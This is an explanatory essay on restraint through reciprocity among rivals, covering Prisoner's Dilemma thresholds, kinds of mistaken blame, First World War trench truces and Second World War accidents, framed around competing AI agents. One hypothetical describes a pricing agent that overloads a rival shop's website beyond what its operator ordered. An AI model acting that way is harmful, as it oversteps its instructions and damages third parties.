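# Restraint through reciprocity among competing AI agents, and how mistaken blame breaks it

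## What is restraint through reciprocity, and what does it depend on?

Restraint through reciprocity is an arrangement in which rivals that could profit by harming each other hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. It requires no treaty or goodwill. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod finds it even among enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War.

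Suppose two online shops, Alder and Birch, sell the same garden furniture. Either could flood the other's website with fake orders on a busy weekend and pick up the customers who gave up waiting. No court would ever hear of it, and the owners dislike each other. Neither shop attacks, because each expects the other to retaliate the following weekend.

Restraint means holding back from a harmful act that would bring an immediate advantage. A shop that has no means of attack, or nothing to gain from one, is not showing restraint. *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes reciprocity as the habit of responding in kind to another's actions, so it covers answering restraint with restraint as well as harm with harm. Defection is the breaking of restraint. Retaliation is harm done in response to harm that a side received or believes it received. Escalation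 is a rise in the severity or scope of harm from one exchange to the next, as when Birch responds to fake orders by stealing Alder's customer records.

The rivals may also be AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it instructions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents use tools such as memory, web browsers and a computer interface, and work with much less human oversight than earlier systems needed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, includes only systems that can break a high-level objective, such as "make money", into smaller goals and plan ahead for it. Two agents with that objective and the same customers are in much the same position as Alder and Birch.

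### Why attack wins a single round

Game theorists study this position through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with two players and two moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, one weekend looks like this:

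| | Birch holds back | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for Alder, 5 for Birch |
| **Alder defects** | 5 for Alder, 0 for Birch | 1 for each |

An agent that attacks alone gets 5, and its victim gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If Birch attacks, Alder gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for Alder in both cases, so Alder doesn't need to guess what Birch will do. Birch faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

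Better information would not help the shops, because the argument assumes only that each shop knows its own payoffs. A promise would not help unless somebody could enforce it. Taking turns attacking each other would not help either, because each shop would average 2.5 a weekend, less than the 3 it would get from steady restraint.

### What changes when the rivals meet again

If the shops face each other weekend after weekend, each can punish or reward what the other did last time. That may be enough to make restraint worthwhile, unless both know which weekend is the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten. No punishment can follow the tenth, so both attack then. Nothing they do on the ninth can change that, so both attack on the ninth as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier weekend, so both attack from the first.

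People mostly don't behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the study, thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also saw that the logic itself changes when the players don't know which round is last.

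Restraint then depends on the continuation probability, *w*, which is the chance that the two sides will meet again after the present round. If *w* is 1/2, each weekend has an even chance of being followed by another. *w* can also represent patience, with later payoffs counting for less than present ones, and the mathematics is almost the same. So an owner who cares only about this month's takings has a low *w*, even if the shops are certain to meet again.

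### How likely must another meeting be?

That depends on how Birch responds to an attack. The harshest rule is permanent retaliation, which game theorists call Grim Trigger. An agent following it holds back until the other side first defects, then defects forever. Nash described this rule in the same comments.

Suppose Birch follows this rule and Alder considers attacking. Alder would earn 5 this weekend where restraint would have earned 3, a gain of 2. From then on Birch attacks every time. The best Alder can do is attack as well, for 1 a weekend where it used to get 3, so it loses 2 on every later weekend that takes place. How many will there be? The next one happens with probability *w*, the one after that with probability *w*², and so on. The expected number is the sum of that series, *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is the better choice when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

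2 × *w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, which means *w* ≥ 1/2.

At exactly 1/2 Alder can expect one more weekend on average, and the loss on that weekend cancels the gain.

Tit for tat is milder. Birch holds back on the first weekend and afterwards copies whatever Alder did the time before. This gives Alder a cheaper way to misbehave. It can attack now, hold back next weekend while Birch takes its revenge, and return to mutual restraint on the third. The gain is again 2. The loss is 3, because Alder gets 0 where it would have had 3, and it falls only if the next weekend happens. Restraint is the better choice when

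3 × *w* ≥ 2, which means *w* ≥ 2/3.

Alder could also attack forever, but against tit for tat this brings the same payoffs as against permanent retaliation, so a *w* of 1/2 is enough to rule it out. Ruling out the trick requires a higher *w*. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) gives the general theorem. If the other player uses tit for tat, a player can do no better than to use it too, provided *w* is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff of mutual restraint, P that of mutual harm and S the lone victim's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so *w* must be at least 2/3.

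Here are Alder's expected total earnings at three values of *w*. The last column repeats the trick, attacking every other weekend.

| Continuation probability | Always hold back | Attack for ever (against either rule) | Attack every other weekend (against tit for tat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

When the chance of another meeting is 0.6, permanent retaliation restrains Alder but tit for tat does not, because tit for tat forgives. Axelrod notes that the conditions that sustain restraint under permanent retaliation are necessary for any conditional cooperation. With these payoffs, no scheme of rewards and punishments will restrain Alder if the chance of another meeting is below 1/2.

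The main reason to choose the milder rule is that permanent retaliation never returns to cooperation. In the early 1980s Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the repeated game. Tit for tat won both. Permanent retaliation came 7th of 14 and then 52nd of 62, the worst result in the second tournament among the 39 programs that never defected first. Some opposing programs defected occasionally to test whether they would be punished. Because permanent retaliation could not announce its threat beforehand, these tests led to mutual punishment that left both sides worse off than cooperation would have. A player following this rule also ends cooperation permanently if it mistakenly believes that the other side defected.

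Tit for tat's reputation has since slipped. It finished fourteenth of fifty in the 2000s tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's, and it's now clear that a rule's success depends heavily on which other rules it plays against. The thresholds for *w* don't depend on any tournament, but meeting them only makes restraint possible and doesn't guarantee it. Mutual attack every weekend remains a stable outcome at any *w*, because a shop that expects the other to attack regardless does best to attack too.

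### What the thresholds take for granted

The calculation assumes that the players meet repeatedly with no known end and that each responds to the other's move in the next round. The players partly determine how long a round lasts. Axelrod suggests treating a round as the time one side needs to notice what the other did and respond, perhaps a year for an arms budget and a week for a shop's prices. If Birch takes ten weekends to notice an attack, Alder may collect 5 each weekend before the punishment starts.

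Restraint through reciprocity also requires that each side can hurt the other. If Birch could not attack, Alder would have no loss to weigh against its gain of 2. The target must also have something to lose and take that loss into account. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling compares such threats to a driver's threat of collision and observes that the driver's threat would not work against an unmanned vehicle. With an AI agent, the money or data at risk will usually belong to the operator, so retaliation can restrain the agent only if the agent gives weight to the operator's losses.

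The stakes must also be roughly comparable. Suppose Alder makes most of its sales in physical stores, so mutual harm leaves it with 2.5 a weekend while Birch gets 1. Permanent retaliation now reduces Alder's payoff by only 0.5 a weekend, so it takes four expected weekends of retaliation to offset the gain of 2. The required continuation probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Similarly, Axelrod notes that the artillery in the trenches had less of a stake in keeping the peace than the infantry because it was less exposed to enemy fire.

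Finally, each side has to know what was done, by whom and why. This is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. In the derivation, Birch retaliates only when Alder attacks, which is why Alder benefits from holding back. If Birch were equally likely to retaliate whether or not Alder had attacked, Alder would give up the gain of 2 by holding back and get nothing in return.

### Three ways to be wrong about a harm

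Misperception is believing that a harmful act took place when it did not, or that none took place when one did. Suppose Birch's website goes down because an engineer installed a faulty update. Birch's owner sees the failed orders, concludes that Alder flooded the site with traffic, and floods Alder's site in return.

Misattribution is blaming a harmful act on a party that did not commit it. A third shop, Cedar, floods Birch's site with traffic from computers it rented in Alder's name. Birch traces the computers to Alder and retaliates. Cedar's attack is a false flag, an act disguised so that the victim blames someone else. A careless investigator could blame Alder even if Cedar had used no disguise.

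Misread intent means identifying the right party but mistaking an accident, or an act that party didn't order, for a deliberate one, or the reverse. Suppose Alder tells its AI agent to keep Alder's prices just below Birch's, and the agent checks Birch's pages so often that it overloads the site. Birch traces the traffic to Alder but wrongly concludes that Alder ordered an attack.

All three cases can end in the same retaliation, but different evidence would have prevented it in each. Birch could have caught the faulty update by reading its own records. It would have needed to find out who rented the computers to clear Alder of Cedar's attack, which may take outside help. Only Alder can show what it told its agent to do, when Birch has little reason to believe Alder.

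Models of repeated games divide noise, or random error, into errors of execution, made in carrying out a move, and errors of perception, made in observing one. The mistake by Alder's overeager agent resembles an error of execution, and the faulty update produces an error of perception. Misattribution cannot arise in the basic game, because with only two players there is nobody else to blame.

### Deterrence and principle

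A quiet weekend may result from one-sided deterrence rather than reciprocity. Schelling defines defence as fending off an assault and deterrence as making someone afraid to attempt it. Deterrence rests on the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve. If only Birch could launch an attack, Alder might leave Birch's other interests alone out of fear, but Alder would have no way to make Birch behave well in return. Under reciprocity, each shop threatens the other.

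Reciprocity still overlaps with deterrence, because its punishing half is a deterrent threat. Schelling argues that such a threat works only if the other side understands which behaviour brings the harm and believes it can avoid the harm by complying. Mistaken blame undermines that belief, because if Alder held back and suffered retaliation anyway, it has learned that holding back does not keep it safe.

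The other alternative is restraint on principle. An owner who thinks sabotage is wrong will hold back no matter what Birch does, and even if Birch has no way to retaliate. This restraint doesn't depend on any belief about Birch, so a false belief can't break it. But it leaves the owner exposed, and against a rival that attacks every weekend, the owner's shop earns 0 every time.

As long as nobody attacks, these motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A shop that would never retaliate, one that plays tit for tat, and one that would retaliate forever all have the same record of weekends without attacks. Their rivals learn which kind of shop they face only after an attack or something that looks like one.

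## How did enemy soldiers keep informal truces in the First World War, and what ended them?

Between the large battles on the Western Front, British, French and German soldiers often avoided killing each other, although their commanders wanted constant attacks. The soldiers called this "live and let live". Opposing units left each other's food supplies alone, aimed to miss, and hit back when the other side went too far.

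Most of what game theorists know about these truces comes from *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth (1980), which draws on diaries, letters and recollections of men who had fought in the trenches. Axelrod, who bases his own account on it, reports that the material covered virtually all of the 57 British divisions, with more than three sources per division on average, and included some French and German evidence. That breadth makes it unlikely that only a few lax units kept truces. The material is weaker evidence of how common the truces were, because a division had many thousands of men and three or four witnesses saw only a little of what it did.

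Estimates of how common the truces were differ. In a note to *The Live-and-Let-Live System in Trench Warfare in World War I*, a chapter of his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod gives Ashworth's figure as about a third of all trench tours by British divisions. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) cites the same pages of Ashworth for a figure of about a quarter of the time. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* (2013), an essay drawing on a 1968 article by Ashworth, gives higher figures from a study of two battalions. Outside major offensives, 35–50% of front-line sectors were quiet, 20–25% were active, and the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. By all of these figures, truces covered half of the line or less.

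### How the truces began

The fighting of August 1914 was mobile and very bloody. Once the armies had dug in, units spent long periods within a few hundred yards of each other. In November a noncommissioned officer noticed that the front stayed quiet while his side brought up rations after dark, and he supposed that the enemy was busy doing the same. Nobody had proposed a truce, but after a couple of such nights the men who fetched the food grew careless, and laughed and talked on their way back.

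Open truces followed at Christmas 1914, when about 100,000 British and German soldiers stopped fighting, according to political scientist Yvonne Chiu's essay *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study. Some of them exchanged gifts and played football between the lines. Crocker (2016) argues in *The Christmas Truce* that the truce grew out of the soldiers' professionalism and the conditions of static trench warfare. People often remember it as a protest against the war, but Crocker finds no act of defiance in sources from the time. If that is right, soldiers could hold back from each other without turning against the war.

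In the following months, soldiers in some places arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one section they reserved eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and a flag marked places where snipers on both sides would not shoot. Senior officers could easily stop these truces. They issued orders against fraternising, court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare.

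Unspoken truces were harder to suppress. Heavy rain made serious attacks almost impossible, so the shooting stopped, and sometimes it didn't resume when the weather improved. In the summer of 1915, one soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the road behind the enemy's trenches, as the road must have been full of ration wagons and water carts. Gunners mostly left it alone, because an enemy deprived of rations would retaliate by cutting off theirs. This restraint could spread from one hour of the day to several, or from one kind of attack to another. Neighbouring units could also see that it worked and copy it.

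### How they lasted

Axelrod treats the battalion as the player in the game. A battalion had about a thousand men, half of them in the front line at any one time, and its enemy was 100 to 400 yards away. It was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for whatever came from its stretch of trench, and small enough to control its own men. Because the trenches were static, the same battalions were likely to keep facing each other. Blame was also easy to assign, since a bullet from the trench opposite almost certainly came from the battalion opposite. Chiu notes that such truces did not develop under other conditions.

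About every eight days, though, a battalion in the line changed places with one that had been resting behind it. The newcomers had no history with the enemy and could easily have started shooting. Axelrod argues that truces survived these changes because the outgoing unit briefed the newcomers on the local understandings, sometimes saying only that the Germans weren't bad fellows and would leave alone anyone who left them alone. The departing battalion also had a reason to resist any temptation it might have felt to attack on its last night and let its successor suffer the reprisal, since the two were swapping places and it could expect to be back.

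A long quiet spell could look like weakness. To avoid this, German snipers shot at spots on cottage walls until they had cut a hole, and gunners occasionally fired a few very accurate shots. Chiu describes soldiers who repeatedly "just missed" their targets, which kept the peace while showing that they could have hit them.

Much of the shelling became a harmless routine. One British gun fired at seven every evening, always at the same spot, and some curious Germans would crawl out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Elsewhere, a Colonel Jones worked out the German firing schedule after a day or two in the line and planned his walks around it, which alarmed staff officers who didn't know the system. All this looked like fighting to headquarters, but the men on the other side knew when to take cover.

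Routine also made a real breach easier to recognise. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* reproduces a soldier's account of the Germans starting to fire heavy trench mortars into a battered stretch of the British line. The British thought this exceeded the accepted level of violence and retaliated at once with rifle grenades and mortars of their own. The soldier said they seldom retaliated so hard.

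Others describe heavy retaliation as normal. Axelrod finds that soldiers commonly retaliated two-for-one or three-for-one for an unacceptable act. One British soldier wrote that his unit's rifle grenades could kill eight or nine men if they fell into a trench, but that the unit never used them unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because the Germans fired back three for every one.

If both sides had answered every grenade with three, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests this usually didn't happen because the side that had started the exchange could accept the heavier response without retaliating, and because many shots missed. To take an invented hit rate, suppose one shell in five hurts somebody, and each side fires three shells for every enemy shell that does. A harmful shell then brings 0.6 harmful shells in return on average, those bring 0.36,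 and the exchange dies out. It would grow if more than one shell in three did harm, because each harmful shell would then bring more than one in return. Axelrod offers his explanation only as probable and doesn't count how many exchanges ended this way.

Artillery was a persistent difficulty for the truces because gunners had less to fear from enemy fire. Infantrymen shared delicacies with the forward observers who directed the guns, and greeted new observers with the hope that they wouldn't start trouble. Northcott and Alexandrova, drawing on Ashworth, describe a rougher method. When enemy guns shelled them, infantrymen persuaded their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who would then press the enemy gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the enemy guns, which were hard to reach. Soldiers thus knowingly punished men who hadn't fired, because those men had influence over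 the ones who had. Retaliation can evidently restrain an attacker without hitting it, if the people who are hit know why and can influence the attacker.

### The apology for the Prussian guns

A British officer whose unit faced Saxon troops was having tea with one of the companies when he heard shouting. He went out and found British and German soldiers standing on their parapets, the banks of earth in front of the trenches, in full view of each other. Then a salvo of shells arrived. It did no damage, but everyone took cover and the British started swearing at the Germans. One German climbed back onto his parapet and called out that his side was very sorry and hoped nobody was hurt, adding, "It is not our fault, it is that damned Prussian artillery."

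Saxons and Prussians served in the same army, so the British correctly recognized the shells as German but mistakenly blamed the men in front of them. The Saxon corrected the mistake within moments, before anyone had retaliated. The British had reason to believe him because they had just seen the Saxons dive for cover from the same shells, and soldiers who expected a salvo would hardly have been standing in the open. He also put himself in plain view of the armed men he was trying to calm.

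The officer doesn't mention any British retaliation. The apology may have prevented it, though the British might have let a harmless salvo pass anyway. Axelrod reads the incident as moral regret and as a sign that long cooperation had made the two sides care about each other. That may be right, but a man who cared only about his own safety would also have had good reason to shout the same words. The excuse would have been convenient even if the infantry had asked for the shelling, and the British would have had little reason to accept it without the scene on the parapets.

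### Why raids ended the system

All three high commands wanted to stop the truces, which they thought sapped morale. They could make men attack in a large battle because they could see whether the men left the trenches. But between battles they had no good way to tell a deliberate miss from poor shooting. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

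Raids closed this loophole because soldiers could not make them harmless while still appearing to fight, as they could with shelling. In a raid, ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trenches with orders to kill or capture whoever was there. Headquarters could check that the raid had happened, because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties.

Soldiers understood the problem well enough to joke about it. Northcott and Alexandrova quote Ashworth's summary of a short tale invented by a soldier, in which British troops are ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse. One man crosses to the Germans with a stray German dog and offers it and some money to anyone who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans decline, but they offer the body of a man who has just died if the British will bury him decently and call off the raid. Headquarters gets its corpse and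 everyone is content.

A battalion that had suffered a raid could not tell whether it was an isolated attack or the first of a series. The raiders expected retaliation but didn't know when, where or how it would come. They might want peace as much as ever, since headquarters had ordered the raid, but their victims could not see that. Knowing it would hardly have helped, because headquarters would decide when to raid again however the victims behaved.

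Headquarters also decided the size of the retaliatory raid, so a battalion could no longer let an exchange die out by responding lightly or not at all, as had happened earlier. Axelrod adds that the raids gave soldiers a strong sense of duty to avenge fallen comrades, and each act of revenge provoked another.

According to Axelrod, British commanders adopted raiding to show their French allies that they were doing their share, and they expected raids to raise morale and the enemy to lose more men than the raiders did. They were not trying to end the truces, and they did not quite realise that the raids were doing so. Many of their soldiers did realise, and Northcott and Alexandrova note that some predicted the result before the policy began.

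Raiding explains the collapse of the truce system as a whole better than it explains why any particular truce failed. Breaches were common before raiding became widespread, and even then most of the front had no truce. Northcott and Alexandrova, citing Ashworth, add that truces were also upset by tunnelling beneath enemy trenches and by friction within each army between front-line troops and others.

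### Did the soldiers face a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Axelrod thinks that the opposing units faced a prisoner's dilemma. Whether or not the enemy was shooting, a unit that hurt the enemy today improved its own chances of surviving if a major battle came tomorrow, so attacking was the better choice in any single encounter. But both units preferred mutual restraint to mutual harm, and because they met day after day, reciprocity could sustain restraint.

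In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that soldiers held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their risk. He therefore rejects the premise that they faced a prisoner's dilemma. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), he points out that shooting makes a soldier a target, since the enemy may well fire back at the place the shot came from. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot. He credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), her review of Axelrod's book. If Gelman and Gowa are right, the fighting needs a special explanation, rather than the quiet.

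The dispute between Axelrod and Gelman is about how dangerous it was to shoot, which neither of them measures. In the example of the two shops, attacking a rival that holds back brings 5 instead of 3, and attacking a rival that also attacks brings 1 instead of 0. If every attack also carries a penalty for the danger of exposing oneself, the better choice depends on the size of that penalty. If it is less than 1, attacking is still better in both cases, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is more than 2, holding fire is better in both cases, and even enemies who met only once would leave each other alone. If it is between 1 and 2, attacking is better only against an enemy who holds back.

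Axelrod could best reply that his player is a battalion, which benefits as a whole when the enemy grows weaker, while Gelman describes a single soldier, who bears the whole risk of his own shot. Many weapons also exposed their users much less than a rifle did. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* quotes a soldier who called the trench mortar officer the most unpopular man in the trenches. The infantry there were firmly against anyone firing the mortar because they feared the German response.

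Part of the danger that Gelman describes is itself retaliation, because an enemy who fires at the place a shot came from is responding to that shot. If a round is the time a side needs to respond, as Axelrod suggests, the return shot belongs to the next round, and a soldier who holds fire for fear of it is practising reciprocity over very short rounds. One reader commented on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, a blog post about the dispute, that Gelman had ignored repeated play. The reply was that even in a game played only once, no soldier would have had an individual incentive to risk his life by shooting.

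That seems right for a rifleman within sight of the enemy. It is much less convincing for a gunner who could shell a road full of ration wagons from well behind the lines. Soldiers said they left the enemy's rations alone to protect their own, which supports Axelrod's account. Snipers would also have had little reason to show the enemy how well they could aim if holding fire had been safer for everyone regardless of what the other side did.

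Kazuo Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, raises a different objection. If both sides play tit for tat, neither should ever attack, and if one attacks anyway, the retaliation never ends. But in the trenches, attacks happened occasionally and retaliation stayed within limits. Seiyama thinks that more tolerant or contrite versions of the strategy fit better, and that the soldiers used their moves as messages to each other. The evening gun and the near misses support his view that moves were messages. His objection counts against plain tit for tat but not against reciprocity in general, and Axelrod already acknowledges that soldiers often retaliated more heavily than tit for tat requires.

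Northcott and Alexandrova doubt that the model explains much even if the payoffs are right. The soldiers already knew that the enemy would retaliate if attacked and that a truce needed a credible threat behind it, so game theory added nothing new on these points. Axelrod argues that abstract models clarify features that the complexity of real cases would hide. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that this model draws attention away from things that mattered, such as how soldiers managed the constant small breaches.

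It also fails to predict where truces would form. Ashworth's explanation, as they report it, depends largely on the different attitudes and incentives of elite and other units. Truces arose overwhelmingly where neither side was an elite unit. Elite troops in static trenches were as likely as other troops to face the same enemy again the next day, but they mostly went on fighting.

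## Why did some accidents end restraint in the Second World War while others did not?

Attitudes within the armed forces, which Ashworth thought so important in the trenches, also play a large part in one explanation of what happened between Britain and Germany in the Second World War. In 1939 both governments wanted to keep three limits: submarines would not sink civilian ships without first getting everyone aboard to safety, aircraft would not bomb cities, and neither side would use poison gas. Accidents tested all three. The submarine limit lasted about a month, the limit on bombing cities broke down in stages between May and September 1940, and the limit on gas held for the whole war.

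In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Legro (1994) asks why some accidents ended restraint while others did not. Britain and Germany had both reaffirmed the submarine rules in the London Protocol of 1936. At the start of the war they also exchanged pledges not to use gas first, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 required. No treaty covered bombing, but the two governments reached an understanding to spare undefended civilians and cities.

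### The sinking of the Athenia

On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner Athenia about 250 miles northwest of Ireland. Legro puts the death toll at 112. Ocean Liners Magazine's *Athenia Sinks in a Sea of Confusion* (2020) puts it at 118 and attributes most of the deaths to a rescue ship whose propeller shredded a lifeboat.

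Hitler had ordered his submarines to keep strictly to the rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, had repeated the order that same day. U-30's captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the ship had its lights on and was not zigzagging, and U-30 had come close enough on a clear evening to see that it carried no guns. Ocean Liners Magazine instead attributes Lemp's mistake to the ship's unusual behaviour.

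Britain believed the attack was deliberate. It charged Germany "with direct contravention of the rules of warfare", as the Auckland Star's *Mine Blamed By Germans* (1939) reported. Britain blamed the right country but misread the intent, at least that of the German government.

Germany could not correct the mistake at first, because its leaders didn't know what had happened. Lemp had not reported the attack. Hitler and Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, were sure that no U-boat could have done it, and only Dönitz, who had trained the crews, suspected one of his own captains. The first German denial was therefore probably sincere, but it became a lie once U-30 came home on 27 September. Hitler ordered the matter kept secret even within official circles, because Germany had already denied responsibility, and German newspapers later accused Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, of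 blowing up the ship himself. According to The National Archives' *The battle that frightened Churchill*, Dönitz swore the crew to secrecy and falsified the submarine's logs. The British embassy in Washington felt it had to assure the Americans in writing that no British mine, submarine or gun had sunk the Athenia, as a letter from the US Department of State (1939) confirms.

Britain responded with defensive measures rather than by sinking German liners. In Legro's view, some of these measures violated the spirit of the Protocol. German submariners then cited the measures to their superiors as a reason to lift the restrictions. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, while Britain held back from doing the same to German ships until the following spring.

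It is hard to say how much of this was due to the accident. According to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates, the Commons heard on 4 September that British merchant ships had been avoiding their normal Atlantic routes since 26 August, and that orders for convoys on one route had gone out as soon as the war began. So some of the British measures came before the sinking or would have come without it.

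The German navy also had its own reasons to want fewer restrictions. On 22 September a staff officer suggested that the leadership silently approve attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified at Nuremberg that the navy never forwarded such an order. But the suggestion shows why an enemy might refuse to believe in honest mistakes, since the officer wanted captains to record the same excuse that Lemp gave.

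### German bombs on a German city

On the afternoon of 10 May 1940, the first day of Germany's offensive in the west, bombs killed 57 people in the German city of Freiburg, including 22 children. That night, German radio blamed the enemy. The official news agency described Freiburg as an open city without military installations. It threatened that Germany would answer any further planned raid on the German population by sending five times as many aircraft to attack a British or French city.

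Hoch (1956), in *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, established that the bombs dropped on Freiburg were German. The state government of Baden-Württemberg had asked the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich to investigate, and Hoch wrote the study for the institute. Three Heinkel bombers had left Landsberg in Bavaria to attack Dijon. They lost their squadron in cloud over the Black Forest, saw a city with an airfield through a gap, and bombed it. The lieutenant leading them reported that he had hit a target in France. His commander worked out that the time between the bombing and the landing was far too short for a flight home from Dijon but about right for one from Freiburg. The lieutenant was distraught when he understood what he had done.

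Hoch also had physical evidence, because 25 of the 69 bombs had failed to explode. A secret report of 16 May identified one of these as German and noted that its whistle, which sounded as the bomb fell, was attached with both rivets and screws. Only three airfields had repaired their whistles this way, and of those only Landsberg had sent out bombers at the relevant time.

The authorities had evidence before that report that German aircraft had bombed Freiburg. Observers on a hill outside the city had seen German markings through binoculars, and the regional air command had told Luftwaffe headquarters by about five o'clock on the day of the raid. It added that the one French aircraft known to have been in the area could not have carried out the raid at that time. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's head, first complained that he and his air force had disgraced themselves. By late evening, when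 the radio blamed enemy aircraft, he was rubbing his hands with delight. An ammunition depot later examined the remains, but it received splinters and none of the unexploded bombs or their fuses, which carried the identifying serial numbers. It concluded that the bombs were probably left over from the Spanish Civil War and had passed into foreign hands.

German propaganda first blamed the French for bombing Freiburg, and later the British. In 1947 the government of Baden announced that German aircraft had bombed the city on Hitler's orders, which would have made the raid a false flag. German aircraft did bomb Freiburg, but by accident. The claim that Hitler ordered the raid rested on one general's personal opinion, and Hoch's findings rule it out.

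In its preface to Hoch's article, the institute judged that his findings had made the Freiburg accident irrelevant to the origins of unrestricted bombing of cities. In *4. Dezember 1914*, an essay on the air raids on Freiburg, the historian Arnold treats the accusation as a way of justifying German raids. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, wrote in his diary on 13 May that he wanted to exploit the incident but would wait until the Luftwaffe controlled the skies in the west. In August he had photographs of the dead children prepared for use. In September he told officials and journalists that Germany would somehow have to justify the destruction of London to the world.

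### The raids that Germany let pass

Real British raids soon tested the German threat. On the night of 11–12 May, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany. Legro calls this the first strategic raid of the war, meaning one aimed at the enemy's homeland rather than its armies in the field. The raid may have been a mistake. The cabinet was still debating such raids from day to day, and one historian has suggested that Bomber Command acted on its own authority, though Legro finds the evidence inconclusive. British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach again on 14–15 May, along with Aachen. On 15 May the Royal Air Force (RAF) received official permission for a strategic offensive.

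Germany had promised fivefold revenge for a raid that no enemy had carried out, yet it did not retaliate for the actual British raids. Hitler allegedly supposed that somebody on the British side had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted without orders. If so, he may have been right about the first raid, but he was wrong about the raids that followed official permission. He misread British intent in the opposite way to how the British had misread German intent over the Athenia, and his error helped to preserve the limit for a few more months.

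### Stray bombs on London

On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and bombed the city. Legro reports light damage and four deaths. Hitler, furious that the crews had disregarded his orders, sent the men to the infantry, whereas Lemp had received only a mild rebuke.

The next day Churchill, by now prime minister, called for retaliation against Berlin. Legro writes that about a hundred bombers set out for the city, but that seems to be the figure for all targets. According to *Berlin, Germany, France*, a record of that night's operations, the RAF sent out 103 aircraft, about half of them to Berlin. Thick cloud covered the city, and the only bombs to land within its limits destroyed a wooden summer-house. Three of the bombers were lost and three more came down in the sea on the way home.

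Although the attack was feeble, it set off the reprisals that Legro regards as the end of restraint in bombing. The exchange of late August removed the limit on attacking capital cities, but the stray bombs had not started the air attacks on Britain. Hoch cites a German communiqué that dates the promised reprisals from 8 August, more than two weeks earlier.

Legro suspects that Churchill knew the attack on London wasn't deliberate and wanted an excuse. A dozen aircraft doing slight damage hardly suggested a decision to destroy the city, and Churchill had earlier remarked that any one German raid affected very few people. These facts suggest what he should have noticed, but they don't show what he thought. The operations record also mentions German raids on other English cities that night, which would have made the bombs on London look less like a stray incident. The punishment of the crews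 would have been good evidence of an accident, but only to someone in London who heard about it.

### Gas accidents that nobody avenged

Gas killed soldiers in the Second World War, and both sides had many chances to call it an attack. During the German invasion of Poland in September 1939, mustard gas killed or injured several Germans at a bridge near Jasło. The Germans assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, though Legro thinks they were mostly hoping so. The foreign ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda, but Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it, apparently because he feared that the propaganda might start a gas war.

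In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports that Soviet forces had used chemical weapons. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Headquarters decided that it lacked "objective" evidence, conceded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen, and otherwise ignored the matter. That July, the Soviet Union had accused Germany of preparing to use gas, citing a captured manual. Germany promptly explained that the manual was only a training guide and warned that it would respond if the Soviets used it as a pretext.

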